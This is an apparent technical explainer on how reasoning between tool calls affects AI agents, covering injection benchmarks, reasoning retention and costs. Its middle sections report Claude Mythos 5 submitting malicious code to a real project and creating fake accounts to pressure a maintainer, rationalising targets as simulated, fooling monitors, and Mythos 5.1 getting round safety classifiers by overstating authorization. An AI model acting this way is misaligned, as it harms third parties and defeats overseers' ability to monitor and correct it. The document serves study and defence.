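The choice of model and the safeguards outside it both made more difference than thinking. With thinking on, browser attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. VentureBeat reports 50.7% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's "auto mode" is a safeguard that checks tool results for injections before the model acts on them and blocks tool calls that seem dangerous. With auto mode on, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and one attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8, both with and without thinking. For Opus 4.8 with safeguards, VentureBeat reports 0.5% with thinking and zero without, figures that come from that model's system card in May.

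Another benchmark, from the security company Gray Swan, uses injections meant to cause irreversible harm, such as destroying data, sending private data to an attacker or making payments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results from 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, with thinking on for every model. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5, while the rate was between 24% and 53% for most models from other companies. The conditions were not identical, since some Claude requests went to an older model after a safety classifier intervened, and the other companies' safeguards are unknown. The results still show that a model can be easy to fool with thinking on.

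These tests compare thinking on and off, not effort levels, so a developer can't use them to judge whether raising effort from "medium" to "high" would help. In a separate test of whether models refuse harmful computer tasks, Anthropic averaged the results with and without thinking for its Opus and Sonnet models, which hides any difference thinking made.

### Recognizing an attack or being steered by it

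Thinking between tool calls could plausibly make an agent either less or more likely to follow injected text. It could help the agent recognize that the text is out of place. An agent summarizing an email might infer that a request to forward messages must have come from someone else, because the user never asked for that. But thinking could also give the text more influence over the agent. If the email includes a claim that the company's auditors need the messages today, the agent may build a plan around that claim, and the plan then becomes part of what it reads before its next action.

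The two effects can occur together, in which case a success rate shows only the balance between them. Let p be the share of attacks that succeed without thinking. Suppose thinking stops a share c of those attacks but lets through a share s of the attacks that would otherwise have failed. If both conditions face the same attacks, the success rate with thinking is

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)s

For Opus 4.8 in coding, p is 17.44% and the rate with thinking is 7.03%, so thinking must have stopped at least 60% of the attacks that would have worked without it, even if it let through none of the others. In the browser, p is 17.8% and the rate with thinking is 31.5%, so thinking must have let through at least 17% of the attacks that would have failed. Neither account alone fits both results.

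The formula also suggests why thinking made so little difference to the newer models. They rarely fall for injections, so thinking has few successful attacks to stop and many failed ones that it could let through. Thinking helps only when cp is greater than (1 − p)s. If it stops 60% of successful attacks, it makes Opus 4.8 safer in coding as long as it lets through less than 12.7% of the attacks that would otherwise fail. For Opus 5 in coding, where p is only 0.41%, the limit is about 0.25%.

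Another possible explanation for the browser result is that thinking makes an agent better at completing whatever it sets out to do, including an attacker's instruction. An attack counts as successful only if the agent carries out that instruction, so a model that falls for an injection but fails to carry it out would look safer than one that falls for it and succeeds. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to read what the models wrote after seeing the injected text, including in the attacks that failed.

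Evidence from outside Anthropic's tests is also mixed. In the MOSAIC experiments, injections in tool results succeeded less often when the model had no safety block. Fortune (2025) reported a study in which the success rate of direct attacks, where the user sends the harmful request, rose from 27% to at least 80% as the model's reasoning got longer.

### When Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real project

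Things other than injected text can also mislead an agent. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

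In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the challenge and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The model had plenty of opportunity to think between these actions, and in its reasoning it called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

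#### Facts, questions and an explicit prohibition

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and had the model compact it into a summary. They removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the evaluation, or that the model was on the real internet.

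They ran two kinds of test from each version of the summary. In the first, the model resumed the task for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the tool results, so that nothing reached the real internet. In the second, the model answered direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the task. They ran the first test 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, with the model's effort set to "max".

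When asked after about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack or prepared one in every run, even with all 16 clarifications in its context and room to reason.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs, though it is still worrying that it continued in any. Developers would normally put such a rule in the system prompt or the user's message, and Järviniemi and colleagues did not test whether it would work better there. Developers are therefore better off stating what the agent must not do than relying on it to work that out from the facts.

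Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued attacking in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

#### What the models wrote before attacking

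Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model never raised the issue, even though it was thinking at the highest available setting. Pausing to think between tool calls gives a model time to consider harm, but the model can easily use all of that time to work out how to get past the next obstacle.

Raising the issue didn't guarantee caution either. In one example, Opus 5 noted the risk of harming real people and listed evidence for and against the project being part of the exercise. It investigated further, decided that the maintainer was simulated, and continued the attack.

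Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In the most common, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent set up for the exercise because the project contained a file with instructions for Claude. But many human programmers who use an AI assistant keep such a file. Another was that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger. This argument is circular because it assumes that the attack is part of the exercise, and it uses a good reason for stopping to justify continuing.

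Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than the other models, including less capable Claude models, so a general lack of ability can't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They had no access to details of the training and say their evidence for this cause is indirect.

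In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the runs went on, more of its answers described the maintainer as simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. Interleaved thinking can reinforce mistakes as well as correct them if each stretch of reasoning starts from the conclusions of the last.

#### How common the behavior was

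The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to measure how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. All the models used "max" effort except GPT-5.5, which used "xhigh".

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
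| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult. It might attack more often when attacks are easier, and a more capable model might overcome the same obstacles.

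The low figures for newer Claude models are hard to interpret. Those models were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, or how well they keep to what people intend. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain because the model stated in 89% of runs that the tool results were fabricated. Opus 4.8 wrote so much reasoning that it filled its one-million-token context window in 153 of 200 runs, which may have cut some attacks short.

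The investigation shows that maximum effort and accurate information were not enough to make Mythos 5 careful. But it didn't include runs without thinking, so it can't show whether thinking made the model more or less likely to attack. It also covers only cybersecurity challenges, where a model may have reason to expect fake targets.

#### Asking the question separately

Mythos 5 answered questions better when asked directly than when it reasoned about them itself during the task. A harness could therefore pause before a risky action and ask a model, outside the task, whether the action would harm anyone. This check is unlikely to work if the same model answers with the whole trajectory in its context, because Mythos 5's answers got worse as the task went on. A fresh copy of the model that receives the evidence without the earlier conclusions might do better, but Järviniemi and colleagues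 did not test such a check as a safeguard.

Judging single actions well doesn't always make the whole task safer. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested separate guard models that see the user's instruction, the current screen and the agent's next action. The best guard correctly classified 79.9% of 324 actions. The researchers then paired it with an agent on 45 ordinary computer tasks, each with a tempting but unsafe shortcut, such as overwriting a file that the user needs. Without the guard, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, unsafe completions fell to 15, but safe completions stayed at 28, so the guard didn't help the agent find the safe route.

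### Reasoning instead of checking

Mythos 5 ignored evidence it already had. An agent can also reason when it should be gathering evidence, which is one form of overthinking. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem, drawing on work with a harness that was run with 38 models and produced about 154,000 trajectories. When a model reasons for too long, it starts to make assumptions about its environment instead of verifying them. It may then base tool calls on those assumptions or skip a check altogether.

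The problem is older than reasoning models. In the *ReAct* experiments, letting the model search Wikipedia removed invented facts as a cause of failure. Likewise, in the database example, a single query listing the programs that connect to the flagged database could settle whether it is live, which several pages of reasoning about its age, name and owners would not. The query would probably also cost less.

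Gupta and colleagues encouraged their agents to reason just enough to choose the next action and then look for evidence. Telling Claude models to make a specific number of tool calls, such as more than 50, worked well. Gemini and Grok models given the same instruction made empty calls until they reached the target, so the researchers told them to use tools as much as possible instead. They made these observations while building the harness and don't report how much the prompts changed the agents' success rates. They also didn't measure safety.

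An instruction to use tools more could also backfire if the agent has permission to delete things. Querying a database and deleting one both count as tool calls, so a target of 50 calls gives the agent no reason to prefer the query. A developer who wants more checking should ask for it specifically, for instance by requiring the agent to query current connections before each deletion.

The harness also affects this balance, because the model can think only about what the harness shows it. Gupta and colleagues point out that a harness which shortens a long output may remove the test failure the model needs to see. The model will then reason from a false premise, and further thinking may only make it more confident. Their own harness removes the middle of long outputs and keeps the end, where programs usually print errors and final results. It also returns the exact changes after every edit,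 so the model doesn't have to assume the edit worked.

Telling an agent to check more is useful when it lacks information, but these measures would not have helped with Mythos 5, which had 16 statements of the relevant facts in its context and explained them away.

### Whether the written reasoning drives the action

If an agent's written reasoning determines what it does, better reasoning should lead to better actions, and a person reading it should be able to spot problems before they happen. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" when it reflects the process that produced the action. As the rows of dots showed, useful computation can happen without readable reasoning. An agent's stated reason may also accompany an action without causing it.

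The Mythos 5 experiments bear on this because the researchers changed the information they gave the model. If the model attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, evidence against that belief should have reduced the attacks. The evidence changed the model's answers to direct questions but not its attack rate.

This result has two possible explanations. The model may have formed a different belief while working on the task than it did when answering questions, and its reasoning during the task may have faithfully recorded that belief. Some runs fit this explanation, since Mythos 5 kept stating that the maintainer was simulated despite the clarifications. Alternatively, a strong tendency to complete the task may have produced both the attack and the justification for it. Järviniemi and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because the invalid arguments all supported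 continuing. Their evidence can't rule out the first, and they acknowledge that they had no independent way to verify what the models wrote.

A developer can't safely rely on the model's reasoning under either interpretation. If the argument led to the action, the reasoning was faithful but wrong. If the argument was a by-product, correcting it might not have changed the action.

Milder signs of the same pattern appear in ordinary use. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These and a few similar problems occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. In a review of more than a million training transcripts from Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number in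 which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about, so someone who saw only the answer would have had no sign of the doubt.

Justifications like those of Mythos 5 also make agents harder to monitor. Anthropic analyzed a similar incident of its own with Mythos 5 and concluded that an automated monitor would probably have missed the behavior, as Järviniemi and colleagues note. The monitor would have accepted the model's explanation that the targets were simulated. A monitor that compares each action with the permitted scope, without seeing the explanation, would avoid this mistake.

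A model might also become able to choose what its reasoning reveals. Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling the contents of its thinking and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. These results don't show that Mythos 5.1 hides its reasons in normal use, and Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. But a thinking block with nothing alarming in it is weaker evidence of safety when the model can control what goes into it.

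## What happens when earlier reasoning is kept or dropped

An agent is deleting old databases. In step 3 it reads a configuration file and concludes in its thinking that the payroll program opens db_17 once a month, so it leaves db_17 alone. By step 30 it has deleted a dozen other databases and is looking for any it missed. If its earlier reasoning is still in context, the agent can see why it skipped db_17. If that reasoning was dropped, it sees only that it read the file and never deleted db_17, which looks like an oversight.

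The contents of the configuration file are still in the conversation, so the agent could work out the connection again. But it would have to do so every time it considered db_17, and the user could lose the database after a single failure. If the agent had a 3% chance of missing the connection each time, independently, and considered db_17 ten times, the chance of at least one miss would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Keeping the reasoning reduces this risk, but it also means a wrong conclusion from step 3 can still mislead the agent at step 30.

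### Two ways to update the history

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* expresses the difference in two equations. H_t is the conversation history at step t, and ⊕ means adding something to the end. If the harness keeps the reasoning, the next history is

H_{t+1} = H_t ⊕ [assistant(r_t, a_t)] ⊕ [tool(o_t)]

If it drops the reasoning, the next history is

H_{t+1} = H_t ⊕ [assistant(a_t)] ⊕ [tool(o_t)]

Both histories contain the action and the tool's output, but only the first includes r_t, the model's reasoning at that step. Under the second equation, the model can still think before every action, but that reasoning is removed from the history once the model has acted on it.

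A milder arrangement keeps the reasoning until the end of the assistant turn and drops it when the user sends another message. Some of the experiments below drop reasoning after every step and others only between turns, so their results aren't directly comparable.

### Tests in which keeping reasoning helped

MiniMax (2025) published a comparison a week after releasing M2, because many developers were running the model without its earlier reasoning. The scores are:

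| Benchmark | What the agent does | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes problems in open-source software | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| τ²-bench | Serves simulated customers | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | Finds obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that require several tools | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | Searches for answers to research questions | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

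The customer service result is the most relevant to caution because the agent has to follow a written policy while it changes a company's records, but that score doesn't measure harm either.

MiniMax gives no margins of error. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so a difference of 2.2 points is 11 problems and could be partly chance. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* later lists software engineering among the tasks with particularly large gains but gives no figures. In the 2025 comparison, however, software engineering had the smallest gain of the five. One possible reason for the small gain is that a programming agent can recover much of its progress by rereading the code and rerunning the tests.

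He and colleagues ran a similar comparison with DeepTool, their mathematics model. On AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition, accuracy was 25.8% when they discarded the earlier thinking and 30.0% when they kept it. They averaged over eight attempts at each problem, so these figures correspond to 62 and 72 correct answers out of 240. Keeping the thinking helped on all seven of their benchmarks, but the relative gain was 16.3% on AIME 2025 and only 3.2% on the easier MATH500.

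*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a smaller gain. Keeping earlier thinking improved the results of Alibaba's Qwen3 models by about 2 to 5% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a Berkeley benchmark that checks whether models call tools correctly.

### Lost information or an unfamiliar history

These comparisons may exaggerate the value of the information in the earlier reasoning. MiniMax trained M2 on trajectories in which reasoning alternates with actions and tool results, and designed it to carry that reasoning forward. Without the reasoning, the model's history contains a long list of its own actions with no explanations, a format that may have been rare in its training. Its performance could fall because useful information is missing or because the format is unfamiliar. DeepTool has the same problem, since its training examples also included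 the thinking from each step.

A fairer test would be to train one copy of a model with its earlier reasoning kept and another with it dropped, then test each under the conditions it was trained for. Neither MiniMax nor He and colleagues report doing this.

The Qwen3 result is some evidence that unfamiliarity isn't the whole explanation. Qwen3's chat template, which turns a conversation into the text the model reads, removes earlier reasoning by default. So the models had probably seen little earlier reasoning in training, yet they did slightly better when it was kept.

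M2 does better when its reasoning is kept, whatever the cause, so a developer who uses M2 doesn't need to settle this question, but it matters to someone who wants to predict how another model will behave. Li, Jia and colleagues found in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026) that such predictions are unreliable. They ran eight open-weight models on up to 794 BFCL tasks, three times under each condition. In one condition, they deleted the reasoning from all earlier turns but kept any reasoning the model had written since the latest user message.

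Deleting earlier reasoning lowered one model's score by 51.3 percentage points and raised another's by 3.9. Model size didn't explain the difference, since the effects spanned 51.5 points among models with 32 billion parameters alone. Differences in training might explain it, but Li and colleagues did not vary the training. They recommend testing each new model on the intended tasks, with and without its earlier reasoning, before deciding whether to keep that reasoning. Checking the tool calls as well as the final scores is also useful, because deletion caused some models to loop or fail quietly in ways the scores didn't show.

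### Thinking again compared with remembering

Unlike these tests, *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) measured whether an agent broke a safety rule. In a small simulated file system, the agent had to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked one. From time to time, a background job switched a file's lock on or off and announced which file it had changed, but not whether that file was now locked. The agent had to work this out from the starting state and every later announcement. All the announcements and the agent's own commands stayed in the prompt.

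The table gives the percentage of attempts to move or delete a file in which Qwen3-8B targeted a locked one:

| Arrangement | Up to 8 steps | Up to 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8 | 28.5 |
| Reasons at each step, earlier reasoning dropped | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Reasons at each step, earlier reasoning kept | 1.4 | 1.7 |

In the short tasks, nearly all the benefit came from thinking at the moment of action. Keeping the earlier reasoning reduced violations by a further half point, which could be chance. In the longer tasks, it reduced them by nearly three points, cutting the remaining violations by more than half. The agent has more events to combine in a longer task, so an earlier conclusion saves it more work and leaves fewer chances for a mistake.

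These results suggest that an agent that thinks before each risky action can often manage without its old reasoning if the evidence is still in context. In a long trajectory, however, the harness may have summarized or shortened the early tool results. The agent in the opening example could then have neither the configuration file nor its conclusion about payroll in context.

### When an old conclusion is wrong

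Mouseli and Moayedi also tested what happens when a conclusion goes out of date. They selected 75 cases in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked. They then announced a change that locked the file. The notes were part of the model's visible replies, most of which included some brief reasoning.

When the model acted without thinking, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of the 75 cases with the earlier notes in context and in 10 without them. Thinking first helped, but the model still moved the file in 21 cases with the notes in context. In all 21, the file's lock had also changed earlier, and the model wrongly reasoned that the file was unlocked. In a repeat of the test, numbering the announcements so that the model could tell a new change from an old one reduced the errors from 26 to 13.

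Notes that were still correct had the opposite effect. In another 75 cases, the note said that a file was locked, and nothing had changed since. When the model acted without thinking, it made 19 unsafe moves without the notes and 3 with them.

An outdated note does more harm when it leads the agent to take an irreversible action than when it leads the agent to hold back. If the agent's reasoning contains "db_17 is in use" and the payroll program has since moved elsewhere, the agent leaves an unneeded database in place. If it contains "db_12 is unused" and someone has since connected a program to db_12, the agent may delete a live database. A developer who keeps earlier reasoning should still make the agent check a database again just before deleting it, especially if the agent decided long ago that deletion was safe.

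A conclusion can also be wrong from the start. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes agents that make a small mistake early on, such as using the wrong ID or misreading the cause of a fault, and then build on it as if it were correct. Their later work can be internally consistent but still wrong, and they tend to patch individual problems instead of going back to the original assumption. Dropping the earlier reasoning may not remove the mistake, because it may also be in a half-finished program or a table of results.

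*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models were more likely to make errors when their context contained their own earlier errors. Asking them to verify their work did not fully solve this. Google's Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when the harness showed it only the most recent turns. However, the experiment removed whole turns, not just reasoning, and the task didn't depend on older turns. A harness that did the same to the database agent would remove the configuration file from its context along with any mistakes.

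Keeping reasoning also did little for agents that only talk. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash on four kinds of dialogue. When earlier reasoning stayed in context, the model's average scores fell in social role-play, emotional support and persuading people to donate to charity, while its average margin in bargaining rose from 0.51 to 0.57. The tests involved no tool results, so they are weak evidence about agents that reason through a series of files and logs.

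Anthropic tells developers, without giving figures, that preserving thinking has no negative effect on performance. This may be true of Claude on typical tasks, but results for other models show it isn't true in general. Claude Mythos 5 also gives reason to doubt the claim where safety is concerned, since its answers about the software maintainer got worse as its attack continued.

### What each provider keeps by default

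Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models can use all their reasoning from the current assistant turn, as long as the harness returns it or OpenAI stores it. If all 30 steps in the opening example belong to one turn, the agent still has its reasoning about db_17 at the end. The models differ in what happens after the user's next message:

| Model | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Kept |
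| Earlier Claude Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku models up to 4.5 | Dropped |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models | Kept |
| OpenAI's earlier reasoning models | Dropped |

OpenAI calls the two arrangements "all_turns" and "current_turn". GPT-5.6 was the first model family to use "all_turns" by default, and developers can choose either one on models that support both. According to OpenAI, each response shows which arrangement the model used. Choosing "all_turns" can't bring back reasoning that the harness failed to return. Anthropic lets developers override its defaults with a context-editing feature that clears or keeps old thinking.

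DeepSeek-v4-Flash keeps earlier reasoning only in conversations that involve tool calls, according to *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*.

The defaults can matter most when an agent asks for permission. Suppose an agent concludes that it can safely delete db_12 once the nightly backup has finished, and ends its turn by asking, "Shall I delete db_12?" The user replies, "Yes." If the model keeps reasoning only from the current turn, this reply starts a new turn, and the model loses its reasoning about the backup just before it deletes the database. The question stays in context, so including the condition there would have been safer. The problem doesn't arise if the harness holds the deletion call while it asks the user, because the turn hasn't ended.

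### How developers lose reasoning by accident

The simplest cause of dropped reasoning is a harness that doesn't send it back to the model. MiniMax found this in many applications that used M2. Some relied on OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, which has no standard way to return reasoning. Others used Anthropic's format, which has one, but left the reasoning out. A bug can also make a harness discard reasoning, as happened with Claude Code in March 2026.

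#### Switching models

Reasoning doesn't always survive a change of model. On Anthropic's own API, four of the current Claude models can read each other's thinking as follows:

| Switch from | To Haiku 5.5 | To Sonnet 5.5 | To Opus 5.5 | To Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | Same model | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Dropped | Same model | Readable | Readable |
| Opus 5.5 | Dropped | Dropped | Same model | Readable |
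| Fable 5.2 | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Same model |

Among these models, reasoning can pass to a more capable model but not to a less capable one. Anthropic's API drops reasoning blocks that the new model can't read, without returning an error, and the new model continues with only the visible messages, tool calls and results. If the harness keeps the full history, the first model can read its own blocks again when the harness switches back.

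OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only within a family, so it doesn't carry over between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Within a family, switching to a more capable model preserves the reasoning, but OpenAI's guidance on switching to a less capable one is inconsistent. OpenAI gives three GPT-5.6 models of different sizes as an example of models that can reuse each other's reasoning, but elsewhere says the API removes reasoning after a switch to a less capable model in the same family.

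The model may change without the developer choosing it. A routing service can send a request to a different model, and some harnesses fall back to another model when the first one refuses. According to Anthropic, none of the permitted fallback models can read the refusing Claude model's thinking. A refusal is more likely when a request looks dangerous, so the fallback model may take over when the earlier reasoning would be especially useful.

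#### Editing earlier history

Some recent models also check whether anything before a stretch of reasoning has changed. If the harness has changed the instructions, tool descriptions or earlier messages, the model can't use that reasoning. An edit near the start can therefore invalidate all the reasoning in the conversation.

Anthropic applies the check to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A request that fails the check gets an error by default, but developers can have the API drop the affected thinking and continue. OpenAI introduced its check with GPT-6.2 and removes the affected reasoning instead of rejecting the request. OpenAI's check is also narrower in one respect, because developers can delete a whole item without failing it if the remaining items are unchanged.

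Routine edits to the context can trigger these checks. If a harness shortens the configuration file from step 3 to save space, GPT-6.2 loses the reasoning from every later step as well as the text that was cut. A developer trying to make the agent safer could cause the same problem by adding "never touch payroll data" to the system prompt halfway through a task, because this changes the prefix. Adding the instruction as a new message at the end leaves the prefix intact.

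After a prompt injection, the developer should remove every later thinking block as well as the injected text. Even if the harness has deleted that text, later thinking may still repeat the attacker's claims or follow a plan based on them. Anthropic gives the same advice for removing secrets.

Both companies' APIs include a response field called "input_transformations" that reports the reasoning they removed. The field arrives with the model's next tool call, before the harness runs that call. If the call would delete something and the model has just lost its reasoning, the harness can therefore hold the call and ask the model to review the evidence first.

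### Why providers restrict reasoning

OpenAI describes removing reasoning as one of its safeguards against distillation. Anthropic encrypts reasoning and checks the prefix for the same reason. The limits on switching models also guard against distillation, because without them someone could pass a strong model's encrypted blocks to a less capable model with weaker safeguards and try to get it to print their contents.

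These rules protect the providers' models and aren't designed around how cautious an agent needs to be. How the rules affect caution depends on which model takes the risky step.

### Handing a risky step to another model

A common way to save money is to have an expensive model plan a task and a cheaper one carry it out. If Claude Fable 5.2 investigates the databases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 deletes them, Sonnet 5.5 receives the files and logs that Fable 5.2 read but none of its thinking. Any doubt that appears only in that thinking is lost before the irreversible actions begin. The reverse arrangement works better because Fable 5.2 can read Sonnet 5.5's thinking before deciding whether to delete anything. Handing the task to another company's model always loses the reasoning.

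The harness can reduce the loss by asking the first model for a written handover before the switch. For db_17, this could be one sentence stating that the payroll program opens the database once a month and naming the file that shows it. Asking for a factual note like this should be less likely to trigger a refusal than asking for the model's full reasoning. The second model can also use the named file to check whether the note is still correct.

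Thoughts written through Anthropic's old "think" tool stay readable after a change of model or the start of a new turn, because they are ordinary tool calls. The progress updates that recent Claude models write are less suitable for preserving reasoning, because the API returns them as thinking blocks and presumably drops them with the others.

Losing the reasoning can be useful if the second model is reviewing the first. A reviewer that reads several pages arguing that db_12 is unused may accept the argument, including any mistake in it. Mouseli and Moayedi found that their models were easy to mislead in this way. When they replaced a model's current reasoning with text that gave the wrong lock for one file, the model acted on the text even though its own history contradicted it.

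To get an independent review of a proposed deletion, a harness can start a new conversation that contains only the proposal, the user's instructions and the relevant tool results. Switching to a more capable model from the same provider doesn't guarantee independence, because that model may receive all the earlier reasoning.

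## What the reasoning costs in tokens, context and caching

An agent that takes 40 steps in one assistant turn and thinks for 500 tokens at each step writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning. If all of it stays in the conversation, the agent also rereads a total of 390,000 tokens, because each new request includes the thinking from every earlier step. This rereading costs less than the writing when prompt caching works, but several times more when caching fails.

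### Writing, storing and rereading

Providers charge for new thinking at their output price, which is five times the input price on the leading Claude and OpenAI models. A developer can cap the output of each response, but Anthropic points out that this doesn't cap the whole turn. A turn with 40 responses, each capped at 16,000 tokens, could contain 640,000 output tokens, which would cost $12.80 on Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI warns that a model may reach the cap while still reasoning, so the developer pays for the input and the reasoning but gets no answer. It recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first.

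Effort strongly affects this cost. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, reports that on 50 hard programming tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.5% at low effort for $5.35 per task and 30.9% at "max" for $19.00. The extra money also paid for more tool calls, since effort affects everything the model writes. The last increase in effort may not improve results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, raising Claude Fable 5.1 to "max" cost 46% more and added about half a point, which is within the test's random variation.

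Thinking that stays in the conversation also takes up context space. After 40 steps, the agent's 20,000 tokens of reasoning fill only 2% of Opus 5.5's one-million-token window. On some models, though, a long prompt raises the price of every token in it. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, even if most of the prompt comes from the cache. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a threshold of 272,000 tokens, above which input and cached input cost twice as much.

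An agent that retains its reasoning reaches such a threshold sooner. If its first request contains 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, of which 500 are thinking, the higher price on Haiku 5.5 applies from the 47th request. Without the thinking, it would apply from the 62nd.

The third cost is rereading. The thinking from step 1 appears in every later request, while the thinking from step 39 appears in only one. If there are T steps with r tokens of thinking each, the thinking from step t appears in T − t later requests, and the total is

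r × [(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 1] = r × T(T − 1)/2

For T = 40 and r = 500, this is 500 × 780 = 390,000 tokens.

In practice, Claude models tend to do most of their thinking in the first request of a turn. That increases the rereading, because early thinking appears in more requests. If the agent wrote all 20,000 tokens before its first action, it would reread 780,000 tokens, twice as many as if it spread them evenly across the steps. Interleaved thinking therefore costs more than up-front thinking only if the model thinks more in total.

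### The example priced

Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* give these prices per million tokens:

| Type of token | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Input without caching | $4.00 | $8.00 |
| Output, including thinking | $20.00 | $40.00 |
| Input written to the cache | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| Input read from the cache | $0.20 | $0.40 |

The cache-writing prices are for the shortest storage period, which is 5 minutes for Claude and 30 minutes for OpenAI. Astra costs exactly twice as much as Opus 5.5 in every row, so the proportions below are the same for both.

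When caching works, the provider writes each stretch of thinking to the cache once, in the request after the one that produced it, and reads it from the cache in later requests. Of the 390,000 tokens, 19,500 are cache writes and 370,500 are cache reads. If caching fails at every step, the provider reprocesses and stores the earlier thinking in each request, so all 390,000 tokens are charged at the cache-write price.

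| Cost of the thinking over 40 steps | Opus 5.5, caching works | Opus 5.5, caching fails | Astra, caching works | Astra, caching fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating 20,000 tokens | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Rereading 390,000 tokens | $0.17 | $1.95 | $0.34 | $3.90 |
| Total | $0.57 | $2.35 | $1.14 | $4.70 |

Generation makes up 70% of the total cost when caching works, but rereading makes up 83% when caching fails. With caching turned off, rereading would cost $1.56 on Opus 5.5 and $3.12 on Astra, with no extra charge for cache storage.

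These proportions depend on the number of steps but not on how much the agent thinks per step, since r multiplies every term. At these prices, rereading starts to cost more than generation at 154 steps when caching works and at 10 steps when it fails.

A cache failure also raises the cost of the files, logs and instructions in the conversation. If the agent starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step, its 40 requests total 1.96 million input tokens. On Opus 5.5 these cost $0.81 with caching and $9.80 if every request misses the cache. The difference of about $9 is far more than the agent could save by never thinking.

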